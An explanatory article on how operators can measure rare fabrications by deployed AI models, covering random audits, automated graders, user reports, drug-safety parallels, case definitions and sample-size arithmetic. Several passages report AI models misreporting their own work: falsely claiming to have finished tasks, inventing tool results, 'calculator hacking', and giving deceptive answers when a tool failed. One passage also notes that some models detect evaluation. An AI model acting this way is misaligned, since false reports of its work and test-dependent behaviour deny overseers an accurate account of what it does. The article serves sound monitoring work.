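# Detecting rare fabrications in deployed AI models: sampling audits, user reports and drug-safety methods

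## Why rare fabrications escape both users and release tests

A generative AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Most of its answers to everyday questions are sound, but occasionally one contains a fabrication, which is invented content stated as fact. Examples include a nonexistent court case or a drug dose that appears in no reference book. Many writers call this "hallucination", a looser word that often also covers ordinary mistakes, and some prefer "confabulation". The operator, the organisation that runs a service built on the model, is responsible for these outputs but may have trouble detecting them when they are rare.

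OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to the kind of fact involved. A model trained on enough text stops making spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so if the date seldom appears in the training text, the model has nothing to base an answer on, though it can still produce one. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who was one of them, and got three different titles, all wrong. Fabrication is not inevitable, since a model can also answer that it does not know. But if models tend to fabricate obscure facts, their errors concern the facts readers are least likely to know already.

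Even legal professionals can miss fabricated citations. In a murder case in the US state of Georgia, an assistant district attorney misused AI in her work on a brief opposing a new trial, and the brief cited cases that did not exist. Neither she nor the trial judge caught them, and the court used the brief to refuse the new trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026), the state's Supreme Court vacated that order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reported a divorce case in which a trial court's order, apparently drafted by a lawyer, relied on two fictitious cases. The wife pointed them out on appeal. She had a strong reason to look up the citations, and few chatbot answers reach a reader with that much reason to check.

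The wording of a fabricated answer doesn't show that it is fabricated. The High Court of England and Wales, in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, warned that AI tools can produce "apparently coherent and plausible" answers to legal questions. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was asked to find out-of-place phrases planted in documents. When given large batches, the model returned phrases that were in none of the documents, such as "telepathic squirrel". It listed each one in the requested table format, with a page number, a supposed passage of original text and a line of reasoning. Readers could not have told this table from a correct one without opening the documents.

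### What a single user sees

Take an invented service, an assistant that gives 10 million answers a month, and suppose that 3 answers in every 1,000 contain a fabrication. That makes 30,000 fabrications a month. (The rate is made up too, but it is not alarmist: *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 answers in African primary care, about eleven times as much.)

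A user who reads 30 answers a month has a 91% chance of encountering no fabrications, since each answer has a 0.997 chance of being free of them and 0.997^30 is about 0.91. If every user reads 30 answers, the service has about 333,000 users, and about 305,000 of them encounter no fabrications that month. About a third of all users could go a year without encountering one. This assumes that every user faces the same risk. People who ask about case law or drug doses probably face a higher risk than people who ask for recipes, and for a given overall rate, uneven risk makes the share of users who encounter no fabrications even larger.

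People can read a fabrication without noticing it, even when they are looking for one. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, gave 27 people, mostly students, a very easy version of the task. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read a one-sentence description written by an AI model, and said whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained a fabrication, and participants knew that their only task was to spot mismatches. They still got about one sentence in six wrong. Recordings of their brain activity showed that fabricated words they caught drew a stronger response than accurate words did, within roughly the first fifth of a second. Fabricated words they missed did not. These are averages over a small group, but they suggest that a reader who misses a fabrication usually never doubted it, and so has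 no doubt to report.

Fabrications are harder to notice in ordinary use. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people work under time pressure with a chatbot whose answers contained planted falsehoods, including 20 in a trip-planning task. The participants who kept most of the falsehoods in their itineraries pasted in text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, without editing it. In another task, some participants hesitated and asked the chatbot a question, but then accepted the false answer. This last pattern may be weaker outside the laboratory, because the experimenters had instructed the model to give convincing reasons for its errors.

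Weaker evidence from real conversations also suggests that users miss fabrications. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. Users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often when Claude was producing a document, code or an app than when it was simply talking, though some may have checked elsewhere, where Anthropic could not observe it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found two in which the user, offered a choice of answers, picked the one with the most mistakes. One user who did catch a model inventing things was an expert on Italian comics who had set out to test it.

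Asking users about their experience does not solve this problem. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% could not tell. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Most users could honestly give only that answer. More than half of those who remembered a hallucination said they noticed it because of its poor quality. Users therefore tend to remember clumsy hallucinations, which do the least damage.

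If users of the hypothetical service notice half of the fabrications they see, they accept the other 15,000 each month as fact. Only about 4% of users would notice a fabrication they could report, and some of them may not bother to report it.

### Why release tests do not settle the rate

Users cannot supply a fabrication rate, and the tests that vendors (the companies that develop or serve models) run before release may not supply one either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and on 87 papers. It explains that most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a model that answers a test question without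 fabricating may still fabricate the next time. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. NIST's staff conclude that operators need to keep measuring after release, both to confirm that a system works as expected and to catch unforeseen outputs.

The small size of a release test is a serious obstacle by itself. Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical service tests it on 1,000 prompts that perfectly represent real traffic. The test should find three fabrications on average, but chance will vary the count, which will fall between one and six about nine times in ten. A result of one and a result of six could therefore come from the same model. The test is far less likely to catch any particular kind of fabrication. If invented drug doses make up one in a hundred of the service's fabrications, users receive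 300 of them a month, yet the test has a 97% chance of containing none.

Real tests do not mirror traffic, because somebody chose the prompts. OpenAI reports results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions each with a single right answer, for two models that are now well behind the current ones. The older one, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrongly. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered only 26% wrongly, mostly because it declined to answer about half of them. Neither percentage measures how often a fabrication would reach someone who wants help with a letter or a holiday. Accuracy, the score that most published comparisons use, was 24% for the older model and 22% for the newer, so a ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model slightly ahead even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. OpenAI argues that such scoring also does harm, because it rewards a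 model for guessing when it could have admitted that it did not know.

### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has long had this problem. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted how many people had taken each of 200 medicines before the European Union approved them between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for standard medicines and 438 for those with "orphan" status, the EU's category for rare-disease drugs. Only 19 of the 200 had been taken by more than 5,000 people.

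If a standard medicine harms one patient in 10,000, there is an 84% chance that the median trial programme for such a medicine will include no cases. The arithmetic is the same as for the user with 30 answers. To rule out such a harm with 95% to 99% confidence, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 to 50,000 patients and find no cases, according to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*.

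Harms that also occur without the drug are even harder to detect, because the trial must show that they are more common with it. Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone. After a 2007 analysis pooled many trials, US regulators changed the drug's label and the EU suspended its authorisation. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, and the drug raised the odds by an estimated 43%. A single trial would have needed roughly 30,000 patients in each arm to show that increase. The background rate is close to the invented service's 3 in 1,000, so to show that a new model fabricates 43% more often than the old one, a vendor would need test sets about as large as those trial arms.

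Researchers who run drug trials also choose their patients, much as testers choose their prompts. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), which calls for hospitals to monitor AI systems as regulators monitor drugs, notes that trials tend to leave out the very young, the very old and people who take other medicines. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* adds that some side effects emerge only after long use in a mixed population. For these reasons, regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* page says that studies of "several hundred to several thousand patients" cannot anticipate every side effect.

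Fabrications differ from drug side effects in ways that make them harder to detect in some respects and easier in others. A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong, but a reader with a false citation generally does not, so the operator of an AI service can expect less help from the people affected. A drug also stays the same molecule from year to year, while a vendor may change a model within weeks. However, an operator that keeps its logs has every answer the service gave and could in principle check any of them, whereas no drug regulator has a record of every dose and its effect.

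### The terms of measurement

The *base rate* is the true share of outputs that contain a fabrication, which is 0.3% in the invented service. No operator observes it directly, so every surveillance method estimates it or something related to it.

The *denominator* is the number of outputs in which a fabrication could have occurred and been counted. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the fact-checkers found 9 responses with at least one factual error. The error rate is 18% if the denominator is all 50 conversations and 75% if it is the 12 responses that made factual claims.

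Changing the unit of counting can affect how common fabrication appears as much as changing the denominator. Balendran and colleagues explain that, on drug labels, an "uncommon" side effect affects between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 patients, and a "common" one affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. On this scale, fabrication in the hypothetical service would be uncommon if counted per answer but common if counted per user per month, at nearly 9%.

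*Sensitivity* is the share of fabrications that a check flags. Suppose the operator of the invented service runs a check with 90% sensitivity on the whole month's traffic. The check flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fabrications and misses 3,000.

*Specificity* is the share of sound outputs that the check does not flag. The service gives 9.97 million sound answers a month, so even a check with 99% specificity wrongly flags 99,700 of them.

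*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are fabrications. Here it is 27,000 out of 126,700, or 21%, so a reviewer finds nearly four false alarms for every real fabrication. Precision is low because fabrications are rare, not because the check is bad. If half of all answers contained a fabrication, the same check would have a precision of 99%.

### Three sources of evidence

In a *random audit*, experts check outputs drawn at random from all traffic. The share of fabrications in the sample estimates the share in the whole service, as far as the experts can recognise them. But expert time is expensive, which limits the sample size, and an audit of 1,000 answers from the invented service would contain about three fabrications, too few to show which topics or languages have the most.

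A *grader* is an automatic checker, usually another language model, that labels each output as fabricated or not. It can check millions of answers, so it is well suited to finding where fabrications are concentrated, such as in questions about medicines, in one language, or after a particular update. The 99,700 false alarms show that its raw count can't be used to estimate the overall rate. Comparisons between topics are more reliable, provided the grader makes mistakes about equally often in each.

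Reports come from users, professionals who find a false citation, and sometimes courts. Most fabrications are never reported, and the reports have no usable denominator, so they cannot yield a rate. Participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to reply. Reports can, however, reveal a kind of fabrication that nobody had thought to look for and that an audit's written rules and a grader's instructions may both miss. A run of similar reports is a *signal*, a pattern that calls for investigation but does not yet prove anything. If pharmacists began writing to the invented service about doses that appear in no reference book, the operator could run a grader over its medical answers to find such doses, then have experts check a random sample of the medical answers to learn how common the doses are.

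## Deciding what counts as a fabrication and what it is a share of

Before an operator can count fabrications, its reviewers must agree on a *case definition*, a written rule for deciding whether an output is a fabrication. Epidemiologists give the same name to the rule doctors use to decide which patients to count in an outbreak. The operator must also choose a unit of counting and a denominator. These choices explain much of the variation in published rates for OpenAI's models, which range from 0.3% to 59%.

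### Writing the case definition

The operator of the invented service might start by saying that an answer contains a fabrication if it states as fact a specific detail that the model made up. Reviewers can't watch a model make something up, so they look for the detail where it should appear and count it as a fabrication if they don't find it.

| Kind of fabrication | Example | Where the reviewer looks |
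|---|---|---|
| Invented source or entity | A court case that does not exist | Law reports |
| False claim about a real source or entity | A made-up quotation from a real judgment | The judgment |
| Claim unsupported by a supplied document | A notice period in the summary of a contract that has none | The contract |
| False report of work done | A statement that all tests passed, when no test ran | The log of the model's actions |

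False claims about real things are the hardest to separate from ordinary mistakes. One workable rule is to ask whether the wrong detail has a traceable origin. A town's population taken from an old census or a slip in addition is an ordinary mistake, while a precise population figure that appears in no census is a fabrication. Reviewers will sometimes miss an obscure source and misclassify a detail, but they can apply the rule consistently.

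A claim can be true and still be unsupported by the document. If a model's summary says that a contract requires a month's notice when only local law does, it may describe the tenant's position correctly, but the reader will believe that the contract contains a clause it lacks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, checks work against the source documents in a legal test that it lists beside *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual recall. It gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

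Reviewers need the log of a model's actions as well as its answer to catch false claims about what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which models had to answer questions with a broken browsing tool. The older model o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 11% of the time. Some false claims about a model's actions accompany correct answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracks "calculator hacking", in which a model does a calculation with its browsing tool but behaves as though it had searched the web. This can mislead the reader about where the number came from.

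### Borderline cases and severity

The case definition should settle recurring borderline cases before reviewers meet them. Fiction the user requested does not count, and neither do falsehoods in a text the user asked the model to translate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar problem with hate speech, and traces a low score on one test to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

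A guess does not count as a fabrication if the answer labels that particular detail as a guess. An invented drug dose still counts if the only warning is a general one at the foot of the page. If a user asks what happens in chapter 12 of a ten-chapter book and the model describes the chapter, the description counts, even though the user introduced the mistake.

Some prompts require a format that gives the model no way to say it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that used questions about charts with the images removed. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered in 54% of cases, and in 89% when the prompt set a strict format such as "Only output an integer". The reader gets an invented answer with or without the format instruction, so both cases should count as fabrications. But reviewers should record the instruction, because the operator may be able to fix the problem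 by rewriting its own prompts.

Reviewers also need a third label, "unverifiable", for claims they cannot settle. Privacy measures can create such cases. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations with identifying details removed, invented facts appeared to have become more common, but OpenAI suspected that the removal had caused false alarms. If reviewers find three fabrications and four unverifiable answers in a batch of 1,000, they should report a fabrication rate of 0.3% to 0.7%, before allowing for sampling error.

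Severity needs its own column on the review form, so that an argument about how bad a fabrication is does not change whether it counts. The invented service could use three grades:

- *Grade 1*: relying on the detail would do no practical harm, as with a wrong release year for a song.
- *Grade 2*: it would cost time or money that the user could recover, as with a train that does not run.
- *Grade 3*: it could seriously damage someone's health, finances or legal position, as with an invented dose.

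Reviewers grade what could happen if a reader relied on the answer, since they rarely learn what did happen.

Cases near the line between two grades are the hardest to grade. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4. Its automatic monitor was run on 21 transcripts that staff had graded 3, and it gave them a grade of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It did so 69% of the time on 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline. Worked examples from both sides of each line will probably help reviewers more than longer definitions.

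### Testing the definition with two reviewers

A case definition works if two people who apply it separately reach the same verdicts. Suppose two reviewers at the invented service independently label the same 200 answers. The operator draws these from the answers its grader has flagged, about a fifth of which are fabrications, because a random sample of 200 would probably contain at most one fabrication.

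| | Reviewer B: fabrication | Reviewer B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: fabrication | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer A: sound | 14 | 146 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

They agree on 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who labelled answers at random would also agree on many of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

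κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer A marks 20% of the answers as fabrications, reviewer B marks 22%, and they agree on 88% of the answers. By chance they would both choose "fabrication" for 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of answers and "sound" for 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, so they would agree on 66.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

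By a common rule of thumb, 0.64 is "substantial" agreement, but the table shows that the reviewers agreed on only 30 of the 54 answers that either of them marked, even though their totals of 40 and 44 were close. The 24 disagreements are the most useful result. If most of them concern hedged guesses, the operator should rewrite the rule on guesses and try it on a fresh batch. A third reviewer can settle the individual cases.

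Kappa matters more as fabrications become rarer. If reviewer A finds three fabrications in 1,000 random answers and reviewer B marks all 1,000 as sound without reading them, they agree 99.7% of the time, but kappa is zero.

The same difficulty affects a figure that OpenAI published for the grader behind its GPT-5 results. People independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI did not report what share of the claims each side labeled false. If each labeled half of them false, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.5. If each labeled a tenth of them false, chance agreement would be 82%, and 75% would be worse than chance. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed, so an operator shouldn't treat human labels as the truth either.

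### Choosing the unit and the denominator

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 answers from the invented service. Of these, 400 respond to requests that call for facts, and the full sample contains 2,000 checkable claims. The reviewers find four fabricated claims, two of them in the same answer, so three answers contain a fabrication.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 4 / 2,000 | 0.2% |
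| Share of all answers | 3 / 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Share of answers to requests that call for facts | 3 / 400 | 0.75% |

All three rates are correct, and the highest is almost four times the lowest. Multiplying the share of all answers by monthly traffic gives the number of fabricated answers that reach users each month. But that share is a poor guide to whether the model has improved, because it also depends on what people ask. If new users mostly want poems, and requests for facts fall from 400 to 200 per 1,000, the share of all answers will halve to 0.15% even though the model is as unreliable as before, while the share of answers to requests for facts will stay at 0.75%.

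To keep that last denominator stable, reviewers should judge whether facts are called for from the request, not the answer. Otherwise, an answer of "I don't know" would be left out of the denominator instead of lowering the measured fabrication rate.

Rates per claim suit comparisons between answers of similar length, but they can make a model that gives longer answers look better than its users would find it. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each response included more claims. The 3% figure is more relevant to someone who acts on the whole response.

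An operator that wants a rate per conversation must sample whole conversations, because it cannot reliably calculate that rate from single answers. If each of the ten answers in a conversation had an independent 0.3% risk of containing a fabrication, about 3% of such conversations would contain one, but the risks are unlikely to be independent. A model that invents a court case in its second answer, for example, may go on discussing it in the fifth. The operator therefore also needs a rule for repeats. It would be sensible to count the invented case once per conversation and, separately, once for every turn that relies on it. For a rate per user, the operator must also link each person's conversations over a fixed period, such as a month.

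### Why published rates disagree

OpenAI published the first five rates below, and Artificial Analysis the last. They look contradictory only if all of them measure the same thing.

| Model | Rate | What was counted | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | Responses with a major factual error | Responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | Responses with a major factual error | Responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing |
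| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.1% | Responses with errors | Responses to ChatGPT queries, with search |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | Deceptive behaviour of several kinds | Real traffic in a pre-release test |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.32% | Information that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | Turns in a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | Wrong answers | Test questions that the model did not answer correctly |

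The first two rates come from a chart that OpenAI published in August 2025. A language model with web access checked the responses for factual errors, whatever their cause, so ordinary mistakes count alongside fabrications. The rates also depend heavily on counting only major errors. The same chart gives gpt-5-thinking 7.2 correct claims per response and an error rate of 4.5% per claim, major and minor errors together. That is roughly one wrong claim for every three responses, yet fewer than one response in twenty contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or bunched together in a few responses. GPT-4o made about one wrong claim per response.

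The choice of prompts also matters. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, again with browsing, on public sets of prompts that ask for biographies or detailed accounts of objects and concepts, and about 1% or fewer of its claims were wrong. A different grader checked these claims, which may explain part of the gap.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the 0.32% rate of "fabricated facts" (322 per 100,000 turns) in March 2026 to test a forecast made by replaying older conversations. It is close to the rate of the invented service but covers much less. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and counted a turn only if the model presented information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it was not. A chatbot that gave the wrong title for a researcher's dissertation, with no sign of doubt in its reasoning, would not add to the count. The sample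 also left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so it missed many cases where a model could misreport a supplied document.

Williams and colleagues put false reports of work into separate categories. They found that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in 207 turns per 100,000 and falsely claimed to have finished a task in 259. Calculator hacking and false claims to be working in the background add another 44. If no turn belonged to two categories, a case definition that covered these as well as the headline category would give a rate of 832 per 100,000, more than two and a half times the headline figure.

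GPT-5.2 Thinking offers a better comparison, because OpenAI has published several rates for the same model. Williams and colleagues give 268 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns, or 0.27%. The system card gives 1.6%, based on monitors that also read the model's reasoning, but this figure includes false reports about tools, overconfidence and other deceptive behaviour as well as invented facts and citations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports errors in 6.1% of responses with search and 12% without it. Other models checked those responses, and GPT-5.2 ran at its maximum reasoning effort, which many users will not have chosen.

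Under the case definition above, the fabrication rate for this model with search would probably fall between 0.27% and 6.1%. The lower figure leaves out fabrications that the model's reasoning does not reveal, and the upper one includes ordinary mistakes. Both limits are rough because the traffic samples differ and every grader makes errors. The upper limit is more than twenty times the lower, so the range is little help to an operator estimating how many fabrications to expect.

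The 59% from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is instead meant to show whether a model admits ignorance when it does not know a fact. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to guess, leaving out correct answers. Suppose that in the batch of 1,000 from the invented service, the model fabricated in three answers, said in five that it did not know, and got everything else right. Its rate on this measure would be 3 out of 8, or 38%, although 99.7% of its answers contained no fabrication.

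In a November 2026 post, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", Artificial Analysis reported the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If the model had answered 60% of the questions correctly (an assumed figure), it would have been wrong on about 24% of the whole test. The questions are deliberately hard. Artificial Analysis (2025), which introduced the test, found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

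This measure can reverse a ranking. On the SimpleQA questions, o3 answered 46% wrongly without web access and GPT-4o 52%. But o3 almost never declined to answer, so by the Artificial Analysis formula its rate would be about 100%, against 93% for GPT-4o. The measure is useful to an operator whose users ask about obscure facts, because it shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but it can't show how often that happens in the operator's own traffic. By the same measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%, the lowest of the models tested, so leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know.

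OpenAI's newer system cards do not give a production rate more recent than these. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports tests of factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did better than its predecessor on both measures, but OpenAI warned that it expected the error rates to be much higher than those in production. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. An operator that builds a service on Astra would have to measure the rate in its own traffic.

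## How many outputs a random audit must check

An operator can measure the fabrication rate in its own traffic by auditing a random sample of outputs, but fabrications are so rare that a useful sample has to be large. In the hypothetical service, where the rate is 3 in 1,000, experts would have to check about 32,000 answers to estimate it to within a fifth of its true value.

### Drawing and checking the sample

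The operator first lists every answer eligible for the audit, because the result will apply only to the answers on that list. Williams and colleagues, for example, drew turns at random from ChatGPT traffic, but they included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history. If people ask more about illness or legal trouble in those chats, fabrications could be more common there than the published rates suggest. An operator that leaves out part of its traffic should report the size of that part.

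A program then draws the sample, giving every answer on the list the same chance of selection. The draw should cover the whole month, since rates can change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

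Before the reviewers see the answers, the operator removes anything that identifies the model version and shuffles the answers from different versions together. Reviewers might judge an answer more leniently if they knew it came from a new and supposedly better model. The reviewers split each answer into claims and check each claim against the outside source or supplied document that the case definition names.

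Reviewers must not replace answers that are hard to check with easier ones. Suppose a sample of 1,000 answers contains three fabrications. If reviewers skip 20 answers because the claims are hard to check, and one of those 20 contains a fabrication, the audit misses a third of the fabrications it should have found.

Finally, the operator reports how many answers the reviewers checked, how many fabrications they found, and an interval, which is the range of true fabrication rates reasonably compatible with those results.

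### What a sample with no fabrications proves

Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 answers and find no fabrications. The true rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works well for samples of more than about 30.

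If reviewers check 1,000 answers and find no fabrications, the bound is 0.3%, which is also the true rate in the invented service. An audit of that size would therefore have a 5% chance of finding nothing while 30,000 fabrications a month reached users. To show that a service fabricates in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, reviewers would have to check 30,000 answers and find no fabrications. To allow for finding one, they would have to check about 47,000.

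The same arithmetic applies to any rare failure. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a WhatsApp assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care in India. One test measured how often the assistant failed to send users with urgent symptoms to a doctor. In English it missed none of 45 immediate emergencies, which by the rule of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6.7%. On questions based on the same patient profiles, it missed one of 45 in Hindi and three of 45 in Assamese. The assistant may be worse in those languages, or the English result may have been lucky.

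### Intervals around a small count

Once reviewers find a fabrication, the operator needs a lower limit on the fabrication rate as well as an upper one. The formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when the count is small. For 3 fabrications in 1,000 answers, it gives a range from −0.04% to 0.64%, but a rate cannot be negative.

The *exact* or *Clopper-Pearson* interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed count surprising:

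- The lower limit is the rate at which reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three or more.
- The upper limit is the rate at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer.

For 3 in 1,000, the limits are 0.06% and 0.87%. The operator of the invented service would know only that it sends out somewhere between 6,200 and 87,000 fabrications a month. (With no fabrications in 1,000 answers, the exact upper limit is 0.37%, not 0.3%, because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

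The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is usually a little wider than it needs to be, because the number of fabrications reviewers find is always a whole number.

The *Jeffreys* interval is slightly narrower. Its calculation starts with a weak assumption about the rate, equivalent to having already seen half a fabrication and half a sound answer, which is then updated with the audit's results. After x fabrications in n answers, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 3 fabrications in 1,000 answers, it runs from 0.08% to 0.80%. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below 95% at particular rates.

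The same assumption gives a usable estimate, (x + ½)/(n + 1), when the count is zero. Williams and colleagues needed this because they compared predicted and actual rates as ratios, and a ratio with a zero in it is either zero or undefined. The exact interval is safer for an audit that the operator will publish as a guarantee. The operator should choose between the two methods before counting, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the more flattering result.

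### Sample sizes for the invented service

To estimate a rate p to within a relative margin d, with 95% confidence, an audit needs roughly this many answers:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (d² × p)

With a fabrication rate of p = 0.003 and a relative margin of error of d = 0.2, the required sample size n is about 32,000 answers. A sample of that size would contain about 96 fabrications, and that count mostly determines the precision. If fabrications were ten times as rare, reviewers would still need to find about 96, which would take about 320,000 answers. At the original rate, halving the margin to 10% would require four times as many fabrications, and therefore about 128,000 answers.

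It takes fewer answers to notice a large change than to measure the rate accurately. Suppose the operator audits one period before a model update and another after it, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂. Statisticians call that chance the *power* of the comparison. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, each period needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

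answers. For a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% this comes to about 7,800 in each period, in which reviewers would find about 23 fabrications before the update and 47 after it. A 50% rise would take about 26,000 in each. Proving that a repair has halved the rate takes about 15,700, twice as many as proving a doubling, because there are fewer fabrications to count. An operator that repeats the comparison every month will also get more false alarms unless it sets a stricter threshold.

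### When answers come from the same users or prompts

These formulas assume that each answer adds independent information. Suppose the operator picks 3,200 users and has reviewers check ten answers given to each, perhaps because one conversation is easier to read than ten unrelated answers. A user who asks about obscure court cases may receive several fabrications, while one who asks for recipes receives none. The sample still has 32,000 answers, but reviewers learn less from the tenth answer to one user than from the first answer to another.

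The *design effect* is the factor by which this repetition increases the sample an audit needs. If reviewers check m answers from each user, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two answers to the same user are than two answers to different users. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if a user's answers are either all fabricated or all sound.

| ρ, with ten answers per user | Design effect | Answers for a 20% margin | Answers per period to detect a doubling |
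|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 46,400 | 11,300 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 89,600 | 21,800 |

Data from MATRI suggest how large the effect can be. Jha and colleagues compared about 73,000 messages that some 9,500 people sent either to the new assistant or to an older system, and they calculated their intervals by resampling people instead of messages. For the difference in the share of messages about maternal health, the interval is about 1.9 times as wide as it would be if all the messages were independent, so the design effect, which is the square of that ratio, is about 3.6. For the share of messages that included personal details, the design effect is about 2.3. These figures describe clustering in what people write, and the model's fabrications could be more or less clustered. If a design effect of 3.6 applied to fabrications, the operator would need 115,000 answers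 for its 20% margin.

The operator can avoid most of the problem by drawing individual answers from the full list. A simple random sample needs no correction when used to estimate the share of this month's answers that contained a fabrication, even if a few users received most of the fabrications.

Clustering still matters when the operator uses this month's rate to predict the next. One business customer might send the invented service the same template, with only a name changed, 500,000 times a month. If 2% of the answers contain a fabrication, that customer receives 10,000 of the month's 30,000 fabrications. If the customer leaves, the service's rate falls to about 0.21% without any change to the model. The operator can show how much the rate depends on such customers by calculating it with and without the largest accounts, and by resampling accounts as Jha and colleagues resampled people.

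### The cost in reviewer hours

Checking time varies widely, so any estimate of total reviewing time needs assumptions. In the batch of 1,000 answers used earlier to compare denominators, 400 responded to requests for facts. If each of those takes ten minutes to check because it has several checkable claims, and each of the other 600 takes one minute to set aside because it has none, the average is 4.6 minutes per answer.

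| Answers checked | Fabrications expected | 95% exact interval if reviewers find that many | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | 80 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.17% to 0.49% | 380 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.20% to 0.43% | 770 |
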